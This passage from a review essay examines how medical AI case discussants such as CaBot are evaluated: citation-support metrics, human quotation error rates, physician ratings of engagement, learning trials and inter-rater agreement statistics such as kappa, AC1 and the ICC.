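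These conditions were favourable because the researchers had written the questions from the guidelines, so they knew the answers were there. A discussant writing about a rare disease may have no guideline to quote. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date.

### When a source supports only part of the claim

The studies differ most in how they treat partial support, which is common in medicine. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on medical fact-checking in which 62.4% of claims had only partial support. It scores each source 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It then calculates recall (the share of sentences whose citations together give full support) and precision (the share of citations that support at least part of their sentence).

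Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to compare 200 claims from their own citation system with the abstracts of the cited papers. The model labelled each claim as entailed by the abstract, contradicted by it or neutral.

Harmon and Oduya's paper supports the first half of the invented sentence about antibiotics but not the second. The four methods would probably score it like this:

| Method | Result for the invented sentence |
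|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | One statement passes, the other fails, and so the whole answer fails |
| MedCite | 0.5, which counts towards precision but not towards recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partially supported, which passes the lenient measure and fails the strict one |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Neutral, which counts as not contradicted |

The "99% claim-support agreement" that Ahmed and colleagues report in their abstract is the share of claims that the cited papers did not contradict. The papers directly entailed only 53% of the claims. One of the clinicians had separately marked two of the cited papers as off-topic. The automated judge rated claims with those papers as neutral all seven times they appeared in the sample, so they counted towards the 99%. The 53% may be too low, however, because the judge was given only abstracts, and the full papers could have supported more of the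 claims.

Human reviewers also define partial support differently. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers counted a source as partial support if it covered only the broader topic. Zhang and colleagues would have counted the same source as no support, because it backs none of the claim's points. The two studies' percentages of partially supported claims therefore can't be compared.

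Automated judges can miss differences that physicians notice. Three neurologists rated answers from Ahmed and colleagues' system 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability than the comparison answers, but the scores from language models acting as judges showed no such advantage. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the judges' lack of outside data for checking the references, which led them to rate fabricated citations as valid.

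The judge in the quotation study was given the evidence and did much better. Two people labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. Its agreement with them was 0.86 and 0.81, and their agreement with each other was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both people co-wrote the study, so independent physicians might have agreed less. The choice of judge also affects the results. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims rated as fully supported fell from 73.5% to 67.6%, a change about as large as the gap between the best four models.

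### Papers the discussant could have cited

None of these methods detects contrary evidence that the discussant left out, and most measure the quality of the evidence only indirectly. For example, Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and came from high-impact (frequently cited) journals. But a recent paper in a high-impact journal can still report a small study or concern patients unlike the one being discussed.

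CaBot's database also selects journals by impact factor. It covers 204 clinical journals with an impact factor of at least 10, which excludes many specialist journals that publish reports of rare diseases. Buckley and colleagues could use only the 47% of papers that came with an abstract, and CaBot searches those abstracts, not the full articles. It may therefore cite a suitable paper without access to the passage that supports or undermines the claim.

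CPC-Bench includes a test of whether a system can find the paper an expert cited. Buckley and colleagues took 659 clinical claims from conferences published since 2000 and hid the reference for each. They gave the models the publication date and the 500 characters on either side of the gap, and asked for ten possible papers. A language model then checked whether the hidden reference was on the list.

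CaBot found the original reference for 54% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44% and o3 without retrieval for 27%. CaBot runs on o3, so the difference between those two is good evidence that its search tool helps. The size of the gain may be specific to this test, though, because the database contains papers from every journal in the answer key.

The scoring accepts only the original reference. If Harmon and Oduya's paper were the hidden reference for the claim about antibiotics, a model could list ten larger and newer studies of the same effect and still score zero. A model that listed their paper would get full credit, even though the paper supports only half the sentence. Exact matching works better when a claim has one natural source, as the main result of a particular trial does.

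The 46% of claims that CaBot missed therefore can't all count as bad citations. If physicians read its lists for those claims and found a suitable alternative for a third of the claims, its score would rise from 54% to about 69%. Even that score would measure only CaBot's ability to find papers, not whether the citations in its own discussions support its claims.

### How often doctors misquote their sources

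Researchers have checked the references in medical journals since the 1980s. They distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelt name, from quotation errors, in which the source does not support the claim it is cited for.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source seriously contradicted or failed to support the claim, affected 8.0% of all quotations. In one early example, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. In a minor error from the same study, 42 abscesses in 40 patients were reported as "42 patients".

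*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the pair's earlier review (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a total error rate of 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% comes from a change in the calculation. Some studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but authors use each reference about 1.56 times on average. If a checker finds 25 errors in a paper that uses 100 references 156 times, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the earlier result per quotation, they got 17.0%, and they found no sign of improvement over time. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction and estimated 14.5%.

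The human rate of 17% can't be compared directly with the 31% of statements that lacked support in GPT-4's answers, because the human studies checked only claims that had a reference, whereas SourceCheckup also counts claims without one as unsupported. The quotation study also differs because its judge saw only the quoted words, while people checking journal articles could read the whole source. A fair comparison would have the same checkers read the sources cited in an expert's discussion and in CaBot's, without knowing which was which.

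Most of the evidence on human citation errors comes from research articles, so the error rate in case discussions could be higher or lower. If it were the same, a discussion with 20 citations would contain three or four errors on average, one or two of them major. Assuming the errors were independent, only about one such discussion in 40 would have none, so a physician who gave expert discussions full marks for citation accuracy would usually be missing an error.

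### The cost of opening the references

Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracing an ambiguous reference takes 2 to 5 minutes. Their example, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returns more than 600 results in PubMed. At that rate, the time for 20 references is:

20 × 2 minutes = 40 minutes

20 × 5 minutes = 100 minutes

A reference with a working link takes less time to find, but the estimate leaves out most of the work of reading the paper and judging how well it supports the claim. If the discussant used each reference an average of 1.56 times, the physician would have 31 claims to check, which would take one to two and a half hours at the same rate.

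Checking 20 references in each of the 44 discussions that physicians rated in the CaBot study would take 29 to 73 hours. Retrieval tools reduce fabrication but can add to the work of checking. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 references per answer, so checking the references for one answer could take one to nearly three hours.

Physicians who do not open the references can judge little beyond how plausible they look, so their ratings do not measure whether the references support the claims. They may recognise a well-known study or notice that a claim conflicts with what they know. But if someone replaced Harmon and Oduya's paper with a similar one that found the opposite, a physician who had opened neither would probably give the same score.

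Doctors also rely on appearances when they check AI answers in their ordinary work. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described going by gut feeling, rereading the answers or asking the model more questions. Some looked at the kind of source the model had cited, and the study found that checking references gave them "a sense of security". That confidence is reasonable if they read the relevant passage, but much less so if they only recognise the journal's name.

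Checking a random sample would take less time, but a small sample can easily miss errors. If three of 20 references are faulty, a physician who opens five at random has a 40% chance of missing all three. Planting a false reference in each discussion would show whether raters open any. A physician with only a few minutes should start with the references that could change the patient's care. In the endocarditis discussion, that means the paper on blood cultures, because a doctor who wrongly trusted a negative result might stop treating the infection.

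## Rating presentation and learner engagement

Learner engagement, another of the four qualities that physicians scored in the CaBot study, can't be checked the way a citation can, by opening the paper. The physician reads a discussion and guesses how well it would hold the attention of someone else, often someone with much less training. Buckley and colleagues do not say in their methods what should earn a 3 or a 5. CaBot scored higher than the experts on engagement, so it matters what the raters were responding to.

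### What might earn a high score

A discussion of the 61-year-old woman with relapsing fever could engage a reader in several ways. The discussant could state plainly the main argument that pneumonia would not cause a new murmur. They could outline the argument in advance, which teachers call signposting ("I will start with the lungs, where the X-ray points, then explain why I think the trouble is in the heart"). They could withhold the diagnosis of endocarditis until the last page, as in a detective story. Or they could pause to ask the reader which findings a clot in the lungs would leave unexplained.

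Some of these qualities conflict. A discussant who names endocarditis in the first sentence makes the rest easier to follow but removes the suspense. The right level of explanation also depends on the reader. A third-year student may need two sentences on how a leaking valve sends fluid into the lungs, and a cardiologist will skip them. Two physicians can both give a discussion a 4, one because it was clear and the other because it was suspenseful, while a student who got lost on page two would disagree with both.

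Evaluators also consider how reasoning is presented. Medical examiners who thought aloud while scoring students' reasoning considered, among other things, whether the student had a confident, structured approach. A physician in the CaBot study praised one of CaBot's texts for its "human speech patterns" along with its reasoning and its relevance to the patient's history.

Buckley and colleagues also left out conferences in which the discussant had shown figures or tables during the differential. This made the texts easier to compare but limited how the experts could hold attention. A good drawing of a leaking valve, for example, may be the part of a discussion that students remember.

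People use the word "engagement" for at least three different measurements, and often assume that a fourth, learning, goes with them.

| Quantity | How to measure it for the endocarditis discussion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A physician's prediction | A physician reads it and scores it from 1 to 5 | The physician may enjoy an argument that baffles a student |
| Learners' own reports | Students score their interest, or how much they think they learned | Easy reading can feel like learning |
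| Observed attention | Software records how long students read and whether they finish | A student may linger on a page because it is confusing |
| Measured learning | Students diagnose new patients without help | Some students could have done so beforehand |

CaBot's lead over the experts is in the first row only.

### CaBot as a speaker

The physicians scored written discussions, but much of CaBot's reputation as a teacher comes from its videos. To make one, o3 writes slides and a script for each slide. A text-to-speech model reads the script, and software combines the audio with the slides. Buckley and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions to make the narration sound more human, telling o3 to signpost as expert discussants do and to include "uh" and "um" in the script.

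In a 2002 paper that Buckley and colleagues cite, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree argued that speakers in ordinary speech use "uh" to warn of a short delay and "um" to warn of a longer one. CaBot's narrator has no delay to warn of, but the words may still help a listener by slowing the pace, or they may only make the speaker more likeable. Researchers could easily test this by deleting every "um" from a script and having the same voice read it again.

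Khullar (2025), in *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?*, describes a demonstration at Harvard's medical library in July 2025. The patient was a 41-year-old man with fever, swollen ankles, a painful rash on his shins and enlarged lymph nodes in his chest. Daniel Restrepo, an internist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had six weeks to prepare, compared with six minutes for CaBot. Both diagnosed Löfgren syndrome, a form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis. CaBot's opening slide was titled "When Ankles, Nodes, and Syncope Collide", and its narrator got a laugh when she said of a cat scratch that she was "not married to it". Khullar, a physician who trained with Restrepo, thought CaBot's talk was better than many from medical school.

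The two talks probably offered different lessons. Restrepo told the audience to define the problem first, then ask who the patient is, how quickly the illness came on and which symptoms belong together. A student could use those questions on the next patient. CaBot based much of its argument on the position of small nodules in the lungs, a detail that Adam Rodman, one of its developers, said very few humans would have noticed. That observation could teach a radiology trainee something new, but a beginner would have trouble doing the same.

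Rodman also ran a session for hospital doctors in which Restrepo and CaBot both solved the case of a man with fever and back pain. CaBot said "umm" and called a key finding "spicy". The Hospitalist's *Updates from the Frontier* reports that people were still queuing to ask questions when the session ended, and that Rodman was still answering them outside the room half an hour later. This is unusually strong interest, but the article attributes it to the possible impact of tools like CaBot, so the technology may have interested the audience more than the lesson about back pain. A better test would be whether a class still pays attention after watching many CaBot videos, when the technology is no longer new to them.

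An engaging presentation can also be wrong. Khullar later gave CaBot a loose account of a real patient whose large intestine had twisted. The slides were full of invented test results, and the narrator described the sound of liquid sloshing in the patient's stomach when someone rocked him. CaBot also invented a CT scan and diagnosed a twisted stomach. When Khullar entered the hospital doctors' formal summary instead, CaBot did not seem to invent anything, and its diagnosis, though slightly off, would have led to the right operation. A physician who scored the first video for engagement without the patient's record might well have liked the detail about the sloshing. Richard Schwartzstein, quoted in CHEST Physician, advises teachers to check AI-made material for accuracy and for fit with what they are trying to teach, but an engagement score does not necessarily measure either.

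### Side by side in the journal

On 8 October 2025, *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed a discussion by CaBot next to one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, an internist at the University of California, San Francisco, known for his diagnostic skill. The patient was a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen. Dhaliwal and CaBot received the same case presentation and early scans, and neither saw the other's reasoning. Caruso reports that they reasoned differently but reached comparable final diagnoses. The editors printed CaBot's text word for word, including any errors, so that readers could judge it.

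NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors, described the two discussants differently, calling Dhaliwal's reasoning "masterful" and presenting CaBot's as a chance to see the strengths and weaknesses of AI. Arjun Manrai, a computer scientist who created CaBot with Thomas Buckley, told Caruso that the "realness" of the narrated talks seemed to connect with physicians. The Hospitalist gave CaBot the strongest praise, calling it "an exceptional tool" for serving as a discussant. Manrai was judging his own system, and none of these opinions came with a test of what students learned.

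Dhaliwal is wary of using AI to solve cases. He told Khullar that this means "starting with the end", and would rather doctors ask a model to point out trends or details they have missed. Rodman similarly expects trainees to attempt a problem before they use AI. A discussion that supplies the whole argument, even an engaging one, does the reasoning that Rodman wants trainees to attempt first.

### Scoring spoken reasoning separately

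The Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART) has five domains and lets teachers score a learner's patient presentation without scoring how appealing the delivery is. *Teaching Diagnostic Reasoning to Faculty Using an Assessment for Learning Tool* describes how a team from several specialties in the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine created it.

| Domain | What a teacher might hear in the endocarditis case |
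|---|---|
| Gathering data to test a hypothesis | "I looked at her nails because I was worried about her heart valves." |
| Problem representation | "An older woman with three weeks of relapsing fever, a new murmur and worsening breathlessness." |
| Prioritised differential diagnosis | Endocarditis first, with the dangerous alternatives included |
| High-value testing | Blood cultures and a heart scan, without a whole-body scan |
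| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | "The murmur may be old, and I may be giving it too much weight." |

The teacher rates each of the first four domains as minimal, partial or complete, and the last on a two-level scale. The team dropped a planned domain on choosing the right illness script because a listener cannot hear a speaker make that choice. They also added an overall score after teachers said their general impression would include things the domains missed.

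The tool needs some adjustment for use at a conference. The discussant receives the findings ready-made, so the first domain hardly applies. A single sentence can easily satisfy the fifth domain, and a developer could prompt CaBot to include one.

*Psychometric validation of the reconstructed version of the assessment of reasoning tool* (2021), which Dhaliwal co-wrote, tests a longer version with 15 items scored from 1 to 5. The researchers made 18 videos of learners presenting at different levels, so they knew in advance which ones ought to score higher. Each of 152 teachers watched two videos, so each video received about 17 ratings. A handout from Mahidol University lists consistency among the items, and a link between the domain scores and the overall rating, as evidence of validity. The teachers gave the overall rating first, which weakens the evidence from that link, because anyone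 who had just called a learner excellent was likely to score the items to match.

Results from real examinations are mixed. *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE* describes an ART-based tool used on 136 senior students in an exam with simulated clinical tasks. The reasoning items had only borderline internal consistency, though the part on problem representation did better. In *Evaluating clinical reasoning in undergraduate medical education*, 15 examiners used a modified ART to rate 152 third-year students and marked 93% complete on problem representation and 86% on the differential. When most third-year students get full marks, a scale can identify the few who are struggling but would be unlikely to separate Dhaliwal from CaBot.

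### Liking a lecture and learning from it

The best-known warning about engaging teachers is a 1973 study in which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, and had him give a charming lecture on game theory in medical education that was deliberately full of contradictions and double talk. Three groups, totalling 55 people, saw it live or on video, and most rated it favourably. The researchers concluded that satisfaction "may represent little more than the illusion of having learned" (quoted in Education Week, 2014). However, the study had no comparison lecture and did not test learning.

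Four decades later, Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new viewers and asked whether they had learned anything. The viewers still enjoyed it, but most did not believe they had learned from it, which suggests that Dr. Fox entertained people without fooling them. An engagement item with no separate question about learning could not be used to distinguish enjoyment from a belief that one had learned.

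Ware and Reed Williams followed the 1973 study with an experiment, which Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* summarises. They varied how lively the lecture was and how much it contained, then gave 207 students a rating form and a 26-item test. Students learned more when lectures were livelier and when they had more content. They rated lectures with less content lower if the delivery was dull, but their ratings of lively lectures did not reflect how much the lectures covered.

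Coats and Smidchens had earlier asked lecturers to deliver an identical script with more or less movement and vocal variety, and listeners learned more from the dynamic versions. But liveliness could also distort ratings. If physicians behave like those students, they will notice a gap in a dull discussion of endocarditis and miss the same gap in a lively one. CaBot's discussions and an expert's may both be written well enough to affect ratings this way.

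There is more evidence from whole courses. In some universities, several teachers teach the same course to parallel groups, and all the students sit the same exam. A 1981 review of such studies by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and their students' exam results, which would mean ratings account for about 18% of the variation in results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed such studies and put the figure at 1% at most. The high correlations came mainly from small studies, which are more likely to be published when they find an effect.

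The low correlation may arise because parallel groups share a syllabus and a textbook, so their teachers may differ too little for any rating to predict results. This doesn't explain why the small studies, which had the same limitation, found much stronger correlations than the large ones. Students rating a term's teaching are also doing something quite different from a physician rating one text, and the physician's guess could be more or less accurate than theirs.

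Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, found that students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. They randomly assigned 149 Harvard physics students to a polished lecture or to a class in which students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The groups then swapped methods for a second topic. After the active class, students scored about half a standard deviation higher, enough to move an average student to roughly the 68th percentile, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower.

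The researchers thought that students took the effort of the active class as a sign of poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of good learning. The experiment covered two class meetings at one university, and students used to active classes might have judged them more kindly. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest explaining the benefits of active classes at the start of a course. The result suggests that adding a question such as "which findings would a clot leave unexplained?" to a case discussion could help students but make the text less pleasant to read.

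### Trials with AI explanations

Research on AI teaching has begun to measure performance as well as opinion. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues with 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical work. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, either without AI help, with correct explanations from a language model, or with plausible but misleading ones.

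The correct explanations did not improve diagnostic accuracy, and the misleading ones lowered it. Help from the model raised students' confidence, and those who got misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. If the three groups were equal, each had 37 students, so the trial would reliably detect only a gain of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. A smaller benefit from correct explanations is quite possible. The harm from misleading explanations is the clearer finding, and it is directly relevant to CaBot's invented stomach sounds.

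Ong and colleagues compare this with a survey by Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior students through a year of supervised work with AI tools. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Those scores were self-reported, so they belong in the second row of the table of quantities above. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may have contributed to these results, but the different way of measuring may have contributed too.

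Nartthanarung, Plangsiri and Kongmalai, in *Comparative Impact of ChatGPT and Conventional Search Tools on Clinical Reasoning Performance*, used a randomised crossover design, in which each student works with both ChatGPT and ordinary search tools. This design suits a comparison of the tools because each student serves as their own control, but it is less suited to measuring lasting learning because students carry what they learned in the first half into the second.

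### A trial that would test the rating

To test whether an engagement score predicts learning, researchers could take 24 conference cases that the expert and CaBot both diagnosed correctly. Physicians would rate all 48 discussions for engagement before any student saw them. A third version of each case would include the case presentation and the diagnosis but no discussion, and students who got it would spend the same amount of time working out the argument themselves.

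If 480 students each read six cases, with one of the three versions of each case assigned at random, every version would have 40 readers. Software would record how long they read. The students would then say how engaged they felt and how much they thought they had learned, and afterward diagnose new patients without AI. For endocarditis, one new patient might be a young man with fever, back pain and a murmur. Another might be an older man with pneumonia whose records mention the same murmur ten years ago. A student who had learned only that fever plus a murmur means endocarditis would misdiagnose the second patient.

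Six weeks later, the students would diagnose new patients with the same diseases and lookalikes. Physicians who did not know which versions the students had read would mark the answers using something like the reflection grid, and give credit for sound reasons as well as the correct diagnosis. If a quarter of the students did not return, each version would still have about 30 readers.

Each source would have 960 readings in the first round, enough to show fairly precisely whether CaBot's discussions teach better on average. The engagement rating is harder to test because researchers would need to compare the two discussions of each case and see whether the one physicians found more engaging also produces better diagnoses. With 24 such pairs, they could reliably detect only a strong correlation, of about 0.55 or more, so adding cases would help more than adding students.

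If the more engaging discussion usually led to better diagnoses at six weeks, teachers could use physicians' ratings as an easier alternative to testing students. If the more engaging discussion raised students' confidence without changing their diagnoses, a high engagement score would be a reason to check what they had learned.

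## How far physician raters agree

A physician's rating of a discussion is useful only if another physician would give a similar one. If one internist scores a discussion of the endocarditis case 5 for engagement and another scores it 2, the result depends more on who read it than on what the discussant wrote. Researchers test for this by having two or more people score the same texts independently, then calculating inter-rater reliability, which is how far the scores match beyond what chance would produce. Several statistics measure this, and the same scores can look reliable on one and unreliable on another.

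### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement:

percentage agreement = texts with the same score from both raters ÷ all texts

Physician raters can agree often by chance, even without reading the test plans they rate. If two physicians each rate 90% of the plans "exactly right" and the rest "flawed", choosing at random, both will choose "exactly right" for about 81% of the plans and "flawed" for about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

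Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Two raters who score at random get a kappa of about 0, and two who always agree get 1.

The table shows two invented sets of 130 test plans. The raters disagree about 17 plans in each set, but most plans in the first set are good and about half in the second are flawed.

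| | Mostly good plans | Mixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "exactly right" | 109 | 57 |
| Both say "flawed" | 4 | 56 |
| Only the first rater says "flawed" | 9 | 9 |
| Only the second rater says "flawed" | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

In the first set, one rater calls 117 plans exactly right (90.0%) and the other 118 (90.8%), so:

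pₑ = (0.900 × 0.908) + (0.100 × 0.092) = 0.826

κ = (0.869 − 0.826) ÷ (1 − 0.826) = 0.25

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 as a "paradox-resistant alternative", according to AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a two-way choice, if q is the average share of plans that the raters call exactly right, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). In the first set, that comes to 0.174:

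AC1 = (0.869 − 0.174) ÷ (1 − 0.174) = 0.84

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1 over kappa for data like these. The choice can change how a study describes agreement between its raters. Many papers use labels from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted these cut-offs were arbitrary. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was moderate by kappa but substantial by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the labels to AC1.

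AC1 can greatly overstate agreement. The two physicians who chose at random would have an AC1 of 0.78, so the 0.84 in the table is not much better than chance. The low kappa in the first set reflects real disagreement about which plans were flawed. When one rater called a plan flawed, the other agreed only about a third of the time, compared with more than 85% of the time in the mixed set. This is a concern for anyone using these ratings to find flawed plans.

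The low kappa is also imprecise because it depends on so few flawed plans, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.1 to 0.6. Researchers can avoid most of these arguments by publishing the four counts, so that readers can calculate any agreement statistic themselves.

### Agreement on o1-preview's answers

The first invented set resembles a real result. Two physicians who scored o1-preview's test plans for the conference cases agreed on 113 of 130 (87%), but their kappa was only 0.26. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low kappa to "severe class imbalance", meaning that nearly all the plans got the same score. The scores were certainly imbalanced, since 87.5% of the plans counted as exactly right after the raters settled their differences. An earlier version of the paper reports agreement on 113 of 132 plans and a kappa of 0.28. The paradox also appears between the two versions, because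 percentage agreement rose while kappa fell.

The explanation is correct, but it doesn't make the ratings reliable. The study offers little evidence that another pair of physicians would have judged the same plans flawed. The overall success rate is more reliable, since reversing all 17 disputed results would change it by at most 13 percentage points.

The real test plans had three possible scores, and other tasks had more. On a longer scale, a 5 and a 4 are closer than a 5 and a 2, but ordinary kappa treats both pairs as plain disagreements. Weighted kappa takes account of the size of the gap. With linear weights, the formula is:

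weighted κ = 1 − (average gap between the raters' scores ÷ average gap expected by chance)

If two raters' scores differ by 0.3 points on average, and pairing their scores at random would give an average difference of 0.9, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67.

The table gives the agreement between physicians for each task in the *Science* article. The last column comes from the methods in the earlier version.

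| Task | Same score | Kappa | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentials for conference cases | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 | Linear |
| Test plans for conference cases | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 | Linear |
| R-IDEA scores | 79 of 80 (99%) | 0.89 | Linear |
| Grey Matters management cases | Not given | 0.71 | Linear |
| Six older diagnostic cases | Not given | 0.42 | Linear |
| Emergency department differentials | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 | Not stated |

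The emergency department kappa was almost certainly weighted too. An unweighted kappa of 0.51 with 54% agreement would require chance agreement of only 7%. The Bond scale has five scores, so two raters who use them in similar proportions will agree by chance at least 20% of the time. With 54% agreement, their unweighted kappa could be at most 0.43.

The same two physicians scored the differentials for the conference cases and the emergency patients in the earlier version. Their agreement was 30 percentage points lower on the emergency differentials, but their kappa was only 0.15 lower. Most of o1-preview's conference differentials deserved a 5, which makes agreement easy. The emergency differentials came from both models and physicians, at three stages of care, so their quality probably varied more.

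The raters also settled 415 disagreements about the emergency lists by discussion. A score agreed this way may reflect the more confident physician's opinion rather than the average of two independent ones. Many of these disagreements may not have affected the main analysis, which counted both a 4 and a 5 as a success, but the percentage agreement doesn't show in how many cases one rater gave a 4 or 5 and the other gave a lower score.

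The kappas for the management cases and the older diagnostic cases deserve much less weight. o1-preview answered each of the six older cases once, so changing one answer's score by a few points could change the kappa substantially. The kappa for the management cases is 0.71 in both versions of the paper, but the earlier version describes one answer per case and the later version describes three, so it is unclear how many answers the kappa covers.

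For comparison, physicians in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had the much narrower task of judging whether a summary of a patient's record contained a particular fact. A single physician's kappa with the majority verdict of seven was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83). Rating the quality of a differential takes more judgement, so a kappa of 0.66 looks respectable beside that, although kappas from different tasks are only loosely comparable.

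### When nearly every score is perfect

R-IDEA has the highest agreement in the table, and it is the least informative result there. After a third physician had resolved the single disagreement, 78 of the 80 responses had the maximum score of 10. The kappa of 0.89 therefore depends almost entirely on two responses. One set of scores that would fit the published figures is:

- 78 responses that both physicians scored 10
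- one response that both scored 8
- one response that one physician scored 8 and the other 7

This gives a linear-weighted kappa of 0.89. If each physician had instead given a different response an 8 and all the others a 10, they would still have agreed on 78 of 80 responses (97.5%), but their kappa would have been −0.01.

The physicians clearly agreed that o1-preview's answers met the R-IDEA criteria. Almost none of the answers were mediocre, so this agreement doesn't show whether the physicians would have distinguished a 5 from a 7. The scale's development study is much better evidence on that question, because its raters agreed well on notes whose average score was far below the maximum.

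### How many raters a score needs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a numerical scale and can handle more than two raters. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts:

ICC = variance between texts ÷ (variance between texts + error variance)

Researchers have to decide whether to count differences in raters' harshness as error. If one physician gives three discussions 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the two rank the discussions identically. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for consistency ignores the difference in harshness and equals 1. An ICC for absolute agreement includes it and equals 0.67.

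Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual errors. If a single rater's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests for medical AI, reports agreement of 0.43 among clinicians. Twenty clinicians rated 56 AI-written texts, either clinical notes or answers to patients' questions, from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If 0.43 were the reliability of one clinician, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.79 and the average of six 0.82, so six raters would be enough to reach the common target of 0.8.

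But 0.43 is not the reliability of one clinician. Bedi and colleagues took every pair of clinicians who had rated at least two of the same texts, and calculated:

ICC(3,k) = (MS for texts − MS for error) ÷ MS for texts, with k = 2

MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. This version of the ICC estimates the reliability of the average of two clinicians' scores. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives an approximate figure for one:

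r = 0.43 ÷ (2 − 0.43) = 0.27

| Number of clinicians | Reliability if one clinician's is 0.43 | Reliability if the average of two is 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

A reliability of 0.8 therefore takes about eleven clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.43 runs from about 0.30 to 0.59, so the number needed could be anywhere from six to twenty. Some pairs of clinicians may have scored only two or three of the same texts, far too few for a stable estimate. Bedi and colleagues put every clinician's scores on the same scale before comparing them, which removed any difference in harshness. They call the result "absolute agreement", but it can only measure consistency, and the original scores would probably have agreed less.

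*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, repeats the figure and reports that a panel of three language models agreed with clinicians slightly better (0.47) than clinicians agreed with one another. The comparison favours the panel because the 0.47 measures agreement between the models' average ratings and the clinicians' average ratings. The earlier version gives a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the 0.47, so the models could easily have done worse than the clinicians.

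Case discussions are longer than these texts, and physicians may agree about them more or less often. If reliability were similar, a single physician's scores of 4 for one discussion and 3 for another would be very weak evidence that the first was better. Most texts in the CaBot study had only one rating. But the study compared averages over 22 pairs of discussions, and an average over many texts can be fairly precise even when individual scores aren't.

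### Separating the sources of disagreement

Researchers can use generalizability theory to work out which errors averaging removes. They divide the variation in scores among its possible sources, then predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters or cases.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simple example with simulated scores from three people who each rated 120 short texts. The variance was 0.871 for texts, 0.145 for the raters' harshness, and 0.391 for everything else, which includes raters ranking the texts differently. Two formulas give the reliability of an average of n raters:

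G = 0.871 ÷ (0.871 + 0.391 ÷ n)

Φ = 0.871 ÷ (0.871 + 0.391 ÷ n + 0.145 ÷ n)

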